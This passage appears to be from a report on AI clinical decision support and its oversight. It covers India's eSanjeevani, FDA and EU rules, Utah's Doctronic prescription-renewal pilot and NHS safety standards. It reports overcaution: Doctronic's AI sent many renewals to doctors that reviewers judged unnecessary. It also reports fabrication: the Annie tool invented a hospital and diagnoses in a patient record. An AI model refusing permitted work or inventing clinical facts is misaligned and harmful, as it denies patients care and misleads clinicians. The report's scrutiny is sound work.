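The model was trained on records of the service's past consultations. *AI Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS) for Teleconsultations in eSanjeevani*, a preprint on its development, reports that the team extracted about 220,000 records that matched standard medical terms from 64 million consultations, or roughly one in 290. In its own analysis of the earlier consultations, Wadhwani AI had found inaccurate records of symptoms, patients sent to the wrong department, and limited use of treatment protocols. If the model learned from doctors' recorded diagnoses, it may also have learned some of their mistakes. Clinicians reviewed its suggestions before launch, which may have removed obvious mistakes.

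### Three figures that officials confuse

The government publishes separate counts of all consultations, consultations in which staff or patients entered complaints through the structured form, and consultations "aided" by an AI-recommended diagnosis.

| Figures up to | All consultations | Structured complaint entry | AI-recommended diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | – | 196 million | 12 million |
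| November 2025 | Over 430 million | 282 million | 12 million |
| September 2026 | 500 million | – | – |

The March 2025 figures come from the Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Measures taken by the government to use AI*. The November total comes from IANS's *eSanjeevani facilitates over 43 cr telemedicine consultations till November*, and the other two figures in that row come from the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming Healthcare Delivery Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The October 2026 announcement updates only the total.

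The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, lists the 282 million and the 12 million separately in a table, but elsewhere in the same document it says all 282 million consultations involved "AI-assisted differential diagnosis". A written reply to the Parliament of India describes the 282 million as consultations that benefited from standardised data capture, which only means that someone used the form. NewsDrum's *Paradigm shift in healthcare; AI-enabled tools streamlining diagnosis, consultations*, a news agency report, repeats the larger claim.

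India's health secretary, Punya Salila Srivastava, went further in February 2026. ETV Bharat's *AI Has Potential To Reduce The Burden On The Healthcare Workforce* (2026) quotes her as saying that eSanjeevani, "powered by" AI-assisted decision support, had enabled over 449 million consultations. More than 100 million of those took place before the AI component existed. Different statements put the number of consultations AI has helped with at 12 million, 282 million or 449 million.

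The 12 million figure stayed the same from March to November 2025, while structured entries rose by 86 million. Either officials reused an old number or the model almost stopped making suggestions. The ministry also does not define "aided", which could cover every consultation in which the doctor saw a suggestion or only those in which the doctor chose one.

If the March 2025 figures are right, the AI aided about 6% of the consultations with structured entry. The model's short list of diseases and its rules for withholding suggestions may explain the low share.

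### How busy the doctors are

The ministry's announcements do not include the length of calls, although this should be easy to calculate from the platform's logs. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much time a doctor has to consider a suggestion.

The average workload per hub does not look alarming, but the published figures don't show the workload per doctor. The service has 19,473 hubs, where its doctors work, and handles 250,000 to 300,000 consultations a day, or about 13 to 15 per hub. On the busiest day so far, the average was 32. These averages could hide large differences, because one hub might have a single doctor taking calls and another might have ten. The government also reports 241,923 registered healthcare providers, but does not separate doctors from the health workers who assist patients.

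People who have worked on telemedicine in India describe a heavier load than these averages suggest. Wadhwani AI lists high patient load among the problems it found. *Design and Internal Validation of an AI‐Assisted Clinical Decision Support System (CDSS)*, about a separate tool for rural Rajasthan, says the mental burden of seeing many patients limits the quality of eSanjeevani doctors' consultations. Some hub doctors may also have patients waiting to see them in person. Srivastava said that daily outpatient visits in government systems can reach 15,000, according to The Tribune's *AI should reduce burden on our health care workforce*.

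### What has been evaluated

According to the preprint on eSanjeevani's AI, the system improved data capture, "enhanced diagnostic precision" and streamlined the sorting of patients. The abstract gives no figures for these improvements and mentions no comparison group. An Indian government AI centre of excellence both developed the system and carried out the study.

In its application to MIT Solve, Wadhwani AI promised a quasi-experimental study, which compares groups without assigning them at random. The proposed measures included the number of forms completed, the mistakes in them, the time taken to fill them in, and the number of people using the form. These would test the form, which may well be the most useful part of the system, but would not show whether the suggested diagnoses were right.

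The usage study counted assisted consultations but did not measure what happened to patients, which it leaves to future research. The AI component won a Gold Award in India's 2026 National Awards for e-Governance, according to Asianet Newsable's *eSanjeevani crosses 50 crore teleconsultations, expands healthcare*. The award is official recognition of a government project and does not show how often the AI's suggestions are wrong.

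Research on other systems can't show whether eSanjeevani's software improves diagnosis. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, cites a large study in which provisional diagnoses made by video matched in 86.9% of cases, though the rate varied between specialties. This suggests that doctors can diagnose quite well remotely without AI, and that software could still help with the remaining cases.

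Rare diseases are a particular concern. The preprint reports that the form grew from 115 symptoms to 300 by 2025, but Wadhwani AI still lists only 31 possible diagnoses on a page with data from January 2026. If a patient has a disease that isn't listed, the model at best makes no suggestion and at worst suggests a common illness with similar symptoms. Even when a rare disease is listed, a model trained on past consultations has fewer examples of it to learn from.

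In an urgent illness, even a correct diagnosis can come too late. The government has linked eSanjeevani to 112, India's emergency number, which should help once someone recognises an emergency. But no one has published figures on how often the software suggests a harmless cause when the patient needs an ambulance.

Accounts also differ on which languages the service supports. Wadhwani AI's form was available in 13 languages in about 2023, and the government now says the platform supports 15. IMPRI, an Indian policy institute, describes an English-only platform with a translation pilot. These accounts may refer to different parts of the service. Whatever the form's language, a patient's meaning may change when a health officer chooses the nearest option, and the model then receives the wrong symptom.

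Neither the ministry nor Wadhwani AI appears to have published how often doctors accept the suggestions, how often the suggestions are wrong, or how often a wrong one replaces a correct diagnosis. They also do not appear to have published figures on missed emergencies, later hospital admissions or deaths among patients whose doctors saw a suggestion, or on accuracy by language, age or sex. Without this information, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the system is dangerous.

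### One harmful suggestion in a thousand

If, hypothetically, one suggestion in 1,000 were harmful and the doctor followed it, ten million suggestions would produce 10,000 harmful events.

If 50,000 doctors shared those suggestions equally, each would see 200. About 82% of the doctors would have no harmful event, 16% would have one, and fewer than 2% would have two or more. Doctors often would not learn what happened to a patient after a remote consultation, and even those who did would have no reason to suspect a pattern from one or two cases. A study of 1,000 suggestions could also miss the problem, since it would have a 37% chance of including no harmful event.

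Because the official figures are confusing, estimates of how long the system would take to make ten million suggestions vary widely. At the average pace implied by 12 million suggestions from April 2023 to March 2025, it would take about 20 months. If the system made a suggestion in every consultation, it would take five or six weeks.

A national system has one advantage over thousands of separate clinics, because all its cases pass through the same platform. If the platform stores each suggestion with the doctor's final diagnosis, analysts could look for diseases that the model often confuses. They would also need to know what happened to the patients later. Kalinga TV's *AI adoption expands in healthcare* reports that India's digital health programme had linked more than 878 million health records to patients' accounts by February 2026, so these later outcomes may already be recorded for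 some patients.

The same model may also be spreading beyond eSanjeevani. Wadhwani AI says it has "passively integrated" its diagnostic tools into two government hospital record systems. If those tools use the same model, a fault in it could appear in hospitals as well as on calls.

### The case for deploying it

The strongest reason to use the system is the shortage of doctors. Wadhwani AI cites a World Health Organization figure of 0.7 doctors per 1,000 people in India. Many patients who reach a doctor through eSanjeevani would otherwise have to travel a long way, lose a day's pay, wait until they were sicker, or go to someone without medical training. Women account for 57% of the service's use and people aged 46 or over for 40%, according to the government's latest figures. For a woman in a village who cannot easily leave home for a day, a short call with a doctor who can't examine her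 may be far better than the care she would otherwise get.

A general doctor may face a skin complaint, a sick child and a patient with diabetes within half an hour, and a list of suggested diagnoses might remind the doctor of a disease they had forgotten. If one suggestion in 1,000 led a doctor to catch a dangerous disease, ten million suggestions would help 10,000 people. Those people would go without that help if the service waited for a perfect evaluation.

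Most of the improvement in access comes from the call itself. eSanjeevani had passed 100 million consultations by February 2023, before the AI component arrived, and was handling 200,000 to 250,000 a day at about that time. Switching off the suggestions would not force anyone to travel to a distant hospital again, unless the software saves doctors enough time to take more calls. The shortage of doctors is therefore an excellent argument for telemedicine and a good one for asking every patient a sensible set of questions. It supports the suggested diagnoses only if they improve doctors' decisions or save them time, and the ministry could test both by showing them in some consultations and hiding them in others.

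### Indian rules in 2026

India has treated diagnostic software as a medical device since April 2020. The national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, sorts devices into four risk classes and published draft guidance on medical-device software in October 2025. The ministry's announcements about eSanjeevani's AI do not mention a licence or risk class, so they do not show whether the regulator has reviewed it.

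The main rules for the doctor are the Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of March 2020. AI may help a doctor assess a patient, but it may not counsel patients or prescribe medicines, which the doctor must do directly. The guidelines also restrict what doctors can prescribe remotely and prohibit some drugs, including narcotics. Unlike the Chinese rules for online clinics, they allow doctors to treat new illnesses remotely, which is essential for a service like eSanjeevani but increases the risk of a wrong first diagnosis.

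These guidelines predate the AI component by three years. A year after their publication, eSanjeevani had handled only about 3 million consultations, according to *Telemedicine during COVID-19 in India*. Neither the guidelines nor China's national plan for AI in health care sets a minimum time for a doctor's review. It may also become harder to distinguish supporting a doctor from prescribing, since Wadhwani AI now says that its software suggests "treatment approaches" as well as diagnoses.

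According to the Press Information Bureau, all government health AI also follows ethical guidelines from the Indian Council of Medical Research and the IT ministry's AI governance guidelines. The Bureau says these guidelines ensure privacy and secure data exchange, but neither of those protections ensures that a suggested diagnosis is correct.

In February 2026, the government was preparing to launch two further measures. The Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India (SAHI) is meant to provide a framework for safe and ethical use of AI. The Benchmarking Open Data Platform for Health AI will let developers test their models on real health data while keeping the data private. The platform grew out of an October 2024 agreement between the National Health Authority and the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur.

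The platform could provide the first independent accuracy figure for eSanjeevani's model, including for rare diseases and for patients in different states, if the government requires the model to be tested and publishes the result. The test records should exclude diagnoses that doctors entered after seeing the model's list, because these could inflate the score, as similar diagnoses may have done for Akido.

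## What regulators require when a clinician is supposed to check the software

In the United States, software that a clinician can check may fall outside medical device regulation. Makers of most higher-risk devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell them. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. A maker usually decides for itself whether its product qualifies for this exclusion. If it does, the FDA does not check the software's accuracy before clinics start using it.

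### The American test

To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation.

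The requirement for independent review protects patients only if clinicians do the review. But the requirement depends on what the software's maker intends, so the maker may be able to meet it with a clear explanation and a link to a guideline, even if a clinician with a full waiting room never opens the link. An explanation can also make bad advice more convincing, as citations seemed to do in the dermatology experiment.

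The FDA considered automation bias when it issued guidance on these criteria in September 2022. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options, and that in an urgent case they have too little time to weigh other information. It therefore treated software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or supported time-critical decisions. It also advised makers to explain in plain language how the software reached its advice, what data it was built on, how well it performed in testing, and what patient information was missing.

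Developers complained that the rule on single answers forced them to invent alternatives where guidelines pointed to one best treatment, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. Critics including the chairman of the Senate health committee argued that the FDA had added conditions not in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

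The FDA relaxed the rule on 6 January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. The urgency of the predicted event still matters. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* gives the example that software estimating a patient's future risk of heart disease from established clinical data can be exempt, but software predicting an imminent event is a device.

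FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, and that the FDA did not ask for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

### One antibiotic in a four-minute visit

Suppose a doctor has four minutes for a two-year-old with an ear infection. Software reads the typed notes and proposes amoxicillin, with a dose and a link to a guideline. The software does not analyse images. It advises a doctor and shows the basis for its advice.

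| What the software shows | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin only | Device | No enforcement if it is the only clinically appropriate option |
| Amoxicillin and two alternatives, with reasons | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |

Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* explains that software that gives a single recommendation is still a regulated product. The FDA has only said that it does not intend to enforce the rules, so it could return to the stricter policy without a new law.

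*FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". This matters when software recommends only one drug, such as amoxicillin. A child with mild symptoms may not need an antibiotic yet, and a child with a penicillin allergy needs a different one. If nobody asked about allergies, amoxicillin may appear to be the only option because the notes are incomplete. A careful software maker would show a single drug only when the notes rule out the alternatives, but the FDA would not check this in advance.

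Neither version treats the four minutes as a problem. The FDA's concern about urgency is about conditions such as stroke and sepsis, which need immediate treatment. An ear infection usually doesn't, but the doctor still has to decide what to do before the next patient comes in.

It is also unclear whether a list of drugs would protect the child better than a single recommendation. A hurried doctor may choose the first drug on the list, which lends some support to the critics of artificial alternatives. The Lahore experiments on automation bias did not compare the two formats.

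### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device, even if a doctor can check its reasoning and makes the final decision. The Medical Device Regulation puts it in at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, or in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The maker of any device in class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices.

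The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI it classes as high-risk, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs assessment by a notified body. The software that proposes amoxicillin would be high-risk whether it shows one drug or three, but software that only books appointments would not. The notified body is meant to check compliance with both laws in one assessment.

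Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names. The oversight measures must suit the risks and the context in which clinicians use the system.

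Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it, since the Lahore doctors remained susceptible despite their training. Article 14 would be more useful if notified bodies asked makers to show that clinicians working in realistic conditions override the software's wrong advice. The Act requires makers to test high-risk systems against measures chosen in advance, but a maker could probably choose to measure only the software's accuracy.

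Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals and clinics. They must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they suspect a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the maker and the authorities.

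Support could reasonably include enough time to review the output, but the Act does not say so. Article 14 is more specific about AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. It generally requires two people to verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, but has no comparable rule for diagnoses.

Clinics will not have to meet these duties for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act, postponed them from 2 August 2027. The duties apply earlier, from 2 December 2027, to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the group to which the high-risk duties apply directly, so the duties could still change.

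Medical device law still applies in the meantime, and it comes closer than the AI Act to addressing rushed visits. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of errors in use, taking into account users' training and working environment. A notified body could therefore ask how doctors use the software in a crowded clinic, but it doesn't have to ask for a test with four-minute visits.

### Kenya's regulator stepped aside

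AI Consult, the background checker at Penda Health's Nairobi clinics, would probably be a high-risk device in the EU, because it comments on diagnoses and treatments. Agweyu and colleagues report that Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool fell outside its scope. The researchers therefore did not need the permission that some countries require before a trial of an unapproved device.

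Other bodies, including an independent safety board, supervised the 2025 trial instead. An ethics committee at Amref Health Africa approved it, and Kenya's national science commission and the counties of Nairobi and Kiambu gave permission. Patients agreed to take part after learning that the clinic would use an AI tool to assist clinicians.

This was stricter than the American test in one respect, because the researchers had to follow patients and report what happened to them. The monitoring also revealed a configuration error that gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. The team recorded 45 affected consultations before correcting it.

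Even so, the trial's rules relied partly on the clinician as a safeguard. The researchers set no formal rules in advance for stopping the trial early for efficacy because, they explain, the tool advised clinicians and did not manage patients automatically. Yet the expert panel judged most of the clinicians' responses to red alerts unjustified.

Now that the study is over, Penda can keep using the tool or switch to a new model without oversight from a safety board, unless Kenya makes a regulator responsible for it.

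### State laws that depend on human review

American states regulate medical practice, and several have passed laws on AI in care. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and medical practices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health. The message must also explain how to reach a person.

California's disclosure duty does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. The exemption makes sense if the review is careful, but the law does not define careful review. Doctors in the experiment on drafted replies often sent erroneous drafts unchanged. Under this exemption, if a doctor skims such a draft and sends it, the patient could also lose the notice that might have made them question it.

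A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 allows doctors to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois prohibits AI from making independent therapy decisions and requires a licensed professional to approve any psychotherapy treatment plan that AI drafts. Both laws identify who is responsible for the review, but neither sets a minimum review time or requires clinics to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

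### Utah's test of automatic renewals

Utah is testing whether doctors can gradually stop reviewing prescription renewals made by AI. A 2024 law lets its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the company's AI renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not start a new medicine or change a dose.

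A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. It then asks about the condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal if the answers fit its guidelines and otherwise sends the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review. A renewal cost $4 when the service started, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

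The list covers about 190 common drugs, including statins, blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and asthma inhalers. It leaves out controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics. The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it includes metformin, a diabetes medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) gives metformin as an example of a drug for which kidney test results matter.

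### How review is meant to shrink

Under the signed agreement, doctors review less as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News accounts differ from this. Becker's Hospital Review reports that doctors check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which could mean far more than 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checks on 10% of cases in the second phase.

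The change in timing in phase two matters as much as the later cut in numbers. In phase one, a doctor who disagrees with a renewal can stop it, but in phase two the doctor may have to contact a patient who has already started taking the tablets.

Doctronic must send the state a monthly report showing how many requests the AI accepted and refused, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor and the AI agreed, along with a random sample of cases. The company must also report complaints and any harm it learns about. Patients must be told that they are dealing with AI and how to complain to the state. The state can end the agreement at any time.

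The agreement does not specify how often doctors and the AI must agree before review can shrink. It also does not require Doctronic to report how long doctors spend on each case. Its metrics include the time from the patient's request to the pharmacy receiving the prescription, which rewards speed.

The state also agreed not to take certain disciplinary action against a doctor who is only the named prescriber on AI-based renewals and has no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that it is unclear whether the company would be responsible for mistakes, as a prescribing doctor normally is, because courts have not yet had to decide. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI.

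### Results from the first months

After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Where doctors disagreed with the AI, Doctronic's analysis rated the possible harm as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that the system's safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

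Fierce Healthcare gives agreement rates for the first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Reviewing doctor agreed | Reviewing doctor did not |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Do not renew, send to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87 called it overly cautious |

A second doctor reviewed the renewals for which the first wanted more information and approved most of them. If approval by either doctor counts as agreement, agreement with the AI's renewals rises from 91% to 97%. That leaves about 22 per 1,000 requests that neither doctor was ready to approve.

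The 97% figure is generous because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the other 655 renewals too. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they worked from information the AI had gathered, so they could not easily notice a new symptom that its questions didn't cover. Utah has since started an independent review.

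The absence of serious incidents is also weak evidence about phase three. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it, so the record reflects the combined performance of the AI and the doctor. Even 250 patients without a serious incident would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1.2%, and 1,250 with a rate of up to about 0.25%.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company, having seen that the system was too cautious, can tune it to approve more renewals. That could help patients, since reviewers judged that 87 of every 1,000 requests went to a doctor unnecessarily. But retuning changes the balance between missed problems and unnecessary referrals, so doctors would have to check the retuned system before the state could rely on the earlier results.

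### Objections and replies

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in April to suspend the programme immediately. It said it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, although the agreement called for test results to be shared with the board. It also argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without reassessment, a patient might stay on an unsuitable medicine for months or years.

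Utah refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that the programme was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a doctor reviewed every decision. They invited the board to examine the data, and the two sides have since formed a joint working group.

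Two weeks later, the state made almost the opposite argument about doctors' review when it considered, in a May memorandum, whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's full medical record. The state noted that covering doctors in ordinary practices often approve renewals from a queue with "limited individualized review", and that pharmacists and telehealth doctors also renew medicines without a full record. It argued that requiring Doctronic to have the full record would hold it to a higher standard than these existing services.

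The comparison with ordinary practice is fair, and the board's account of a careful reassessment may describe what doctors should do more than what they usually do. But if doctors often approve renewals with little review, a doctor's approval in phase one is weak evidence that the AI was right. The memorandum acknowledges that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, and that a full record is most useful in long-term illness, the programme's focus.

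As a compromise, the state recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment, and document why any of them refused both. Requiring one or the other could exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

The state takes the doctors' criticisms more seriously in the memorandum's other proposals. It wants to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Before renewing blood thinners such as apixaban, the AI would ask about bleeding, recent changes in medicines and planned operations, and send the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also need recent laboratory results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The state had already removed several drugs on experts' advice before launch, so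 these risks remained after one expert review.

The state also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company claimed it could not be liable for malpractice and generally capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions.

National medical bodies object mainly to what comes after phase one. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently with real patients. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, warned of serious risks if doctors have no input. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News for *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that if a patient mentions a headache or a rash when asking for a prescription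 renewal, for example, a clinician must judge whether the medicine caused it.

Doctronic says its software checks more than most doctors do. Oskowitz has argued that, within narrow limits, it can be more thorough than a rushed visit (Medical Economics, 2026). It may ask more questions, since it can ask about interactions and allergies every time. He has also called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which no evidence supports.

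The company's main figure from before the launch, which helped persuade Utah to go ahead, was a 99.2% match between the AI's treatment plans and doctors' plans in 500 urgent care cases. But urgent care patients usually have a new complaint, while a renewal depends on noticing what has changed since the last prescription. In the same study, the AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, so the treatment figure may be higher because different diagnoses often lead to similar treatment.

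The stronger argument for the programme is that running out of medicine harms people. The state cites an estimate of 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from patients not taking medicines as prescribed. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, including its cost. Faster renewal could help with part of that. Utah would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renew in the usual way to find out how much it helps.

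The FDA has largely stayed out of the question of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals. It told Politico that the matter fell outside its responsibilities, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) says that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The FDA's position seems inconsistent with the test for decision support software, which makes a clinician's independent review a condition of exemption, because Doctronic plans to approve most renewals without that review.

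According to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026), Utah has pilots with three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

### How much time the rules assume

Like the Chinese and Indian rules, none of these systems sets a minimum time for review.

| System | What it expects of the reviewer | Evidence required that review catches errors |
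|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Ability to review the basis of the advice | None |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 for devices | Competence, training, authority, support and awareness of automation bias | No specific test |
| Kenyan trial | Freedom to accept or ignore the advice | None in advance, though the trial measured responses and outcomes |
| Utah, phase one | A doctor's approval of every renewal | Agreement rates, with no required test of the reviewers |

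A fixed minimum review time would be a crude rule, because ten seconds may be enough to renew an allergy tablet but far too little for a blood thinner. A doctor could also meet the minimum by leaving a case open while doing something else. Recording review times would still help regulators find doctors who approve renewals without reading them.

Utah's plan to review only a sample in phase three could make better use of doctors' time if the reviews are thorough. Spending ten minutes on each of 5 to 10% of renewals takes the same total time as spending 30 to 60 seconds on every one. In ten minutes, a doctor could telephone the patient and discover a symptom that the AI missed. But no doctor would check the other renewals. If 1% of 10,000 monthly renewals were unsafe, perfect reviewers of a 5 to 10% sample would find only five to ten of the 100 unsafe ones. That would be enough to reveal a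 problem with the software, but many patients would already have received unsafe renewals.

Utah could use phase one to test the reviewing doctors before relying on their judgement. It could add invented cases with known errors to their queue, such as a patient on apixaban who has mentioned black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The doctors would know that some cases were invented but not which ones, and no real patient would be at risk. If they approved half of the dangerous renewals, a 91% agreement rate would be much weaker evidence than it appears.

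## How hospitals and practices check AI after it goes live

In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties in London received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health, had written a summary that put the diagnosis in his medical record. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes how the diagnosis got there.

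Annie is an AI tool that reads documents sent to a general practice and suggests a summary and codes for the patient's record. One man had recently been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but Annie's summary did not mention it. The summary gave the sender's address as "Health Hospital, 456 Care Road, Health City". It described chest pain and breathlessness from probable heart disease, as well as type 2 diabetes, and listed drugs and doses.

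A medical summariser, the staff member who processes these documents, noticed the mistake and started to correct it. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, the summariser was then distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. That entry presumably led to the screening invitation. The patient thought the letter was a clerical error, but at a routine blood test the next day, the nurse asked about his diabetes and went through the record with him.

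Noble called this a one-off human error. He said the practice makes limited, supervised use of AI and that a person reviews every document before filing it. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions. Another NHS employee told her that such mistakes are "fairly inevitable" if AI produces completely inaccurate summaries, and that many elderly or less literate patients might never notice.

Noble's account explains only the last step, not why Annie invented a hospital or why the software made it so easy to save the draft over the correction. A simple automatic check for made-up postcodes could have stopped the document before anyone had to read it. The practice could call the error a one-off only if it had searched other patients' records for similar errors, and Nolan's article mentions no such search. A log of completed reviews would not have helped, because a person had opened the document,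 worked on it and filed it.

### The NHS safety standards

England has two mandatory safety standards for health software, whether or not the product is a medical device. DCB0129 covers the supplier, and DCB0160 covers the hospital or practice that uses the product. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009, the current versions date from 2018, and the Health and Social Care Act 2012 gives them legal force.

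Each organisation must name a clinical safety officer, a clinician who takes responsibility for the safety work. It must also keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt someone and what the organisation has done about it. The safety case is the argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a tool like Annie, one invented entry in a practice's hazard log might look like this:

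| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The summary adds a disease the patient does not have |
| Causes | The AI invents details; a reviewer saves the wrong version |
| Possible harm | Unnecessary treatment, or a doctor who overlooks the real illness |
| Controls | Staff compare the summary with the letter; the software rejects unknown hospital addresses; a correction replaces the draft |
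| Evidence | A monthly comparison of randomly chosen summaries with the original letters |

Suppliers and users have separate duties because they know different things. Anima can measure how often Annie's summaries match the original letters, but only the practice knows who reviews the summaries, how many that person handles in an hour and how often phone calls interrupt the work.

### Missing safety records

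Most NHS organisations cannot show that they have done this work. In early 2025, researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 organisations, and 178 supplied at least some data, covering 14,747 uses of digital technology. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that about 70% of these had no documented assurance under the two standards. In the median organisation, 25.6% of technologies were fully assured. Healthcare in Europe reports that a later analysis by the same researchers counted 14,848 technologies, of which 17% were fully assured. This overall share is probably lower than the median because organisations with many technologies had assured a smaller proportion of them.

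These figures cover all kinds of digital technology, not only AI. A product without documents is not necessarily dangerous, because the hospital may have assessed it carefully and lost the file. But then nobody can check whether the assessment covered the way staff now use the product.

One reply to a similar request suggests why the records are so poor. The hospital trust for Doncaster and Bassetlaw held no validated data on its compliance (DBTH, 2025). When asked how many full-time equivalent safety officers it had, the trust said that safety work was a small part of several people's roles.

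According to BMJ Group, the researchers complain that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance, although the law requires it. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* notes that the study left out primary care. So compliance is unknown in general practices like the one in London, which are much smaller than hospital trusts and have fewer people to do the work.

NHS England is revising two safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, partly because of AI that supports clinical decisions. Its public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. It has also simplified the separate checklist that suppliers complete before selling to the NHS. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that the safety officer named in the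 checklist no longer has to take NHS Digital's training. Fewer requirements may help small suppliers, but the new checklist will not improve safety if buyers still do not check suppliers' answers.

### Rules for AI note-takers

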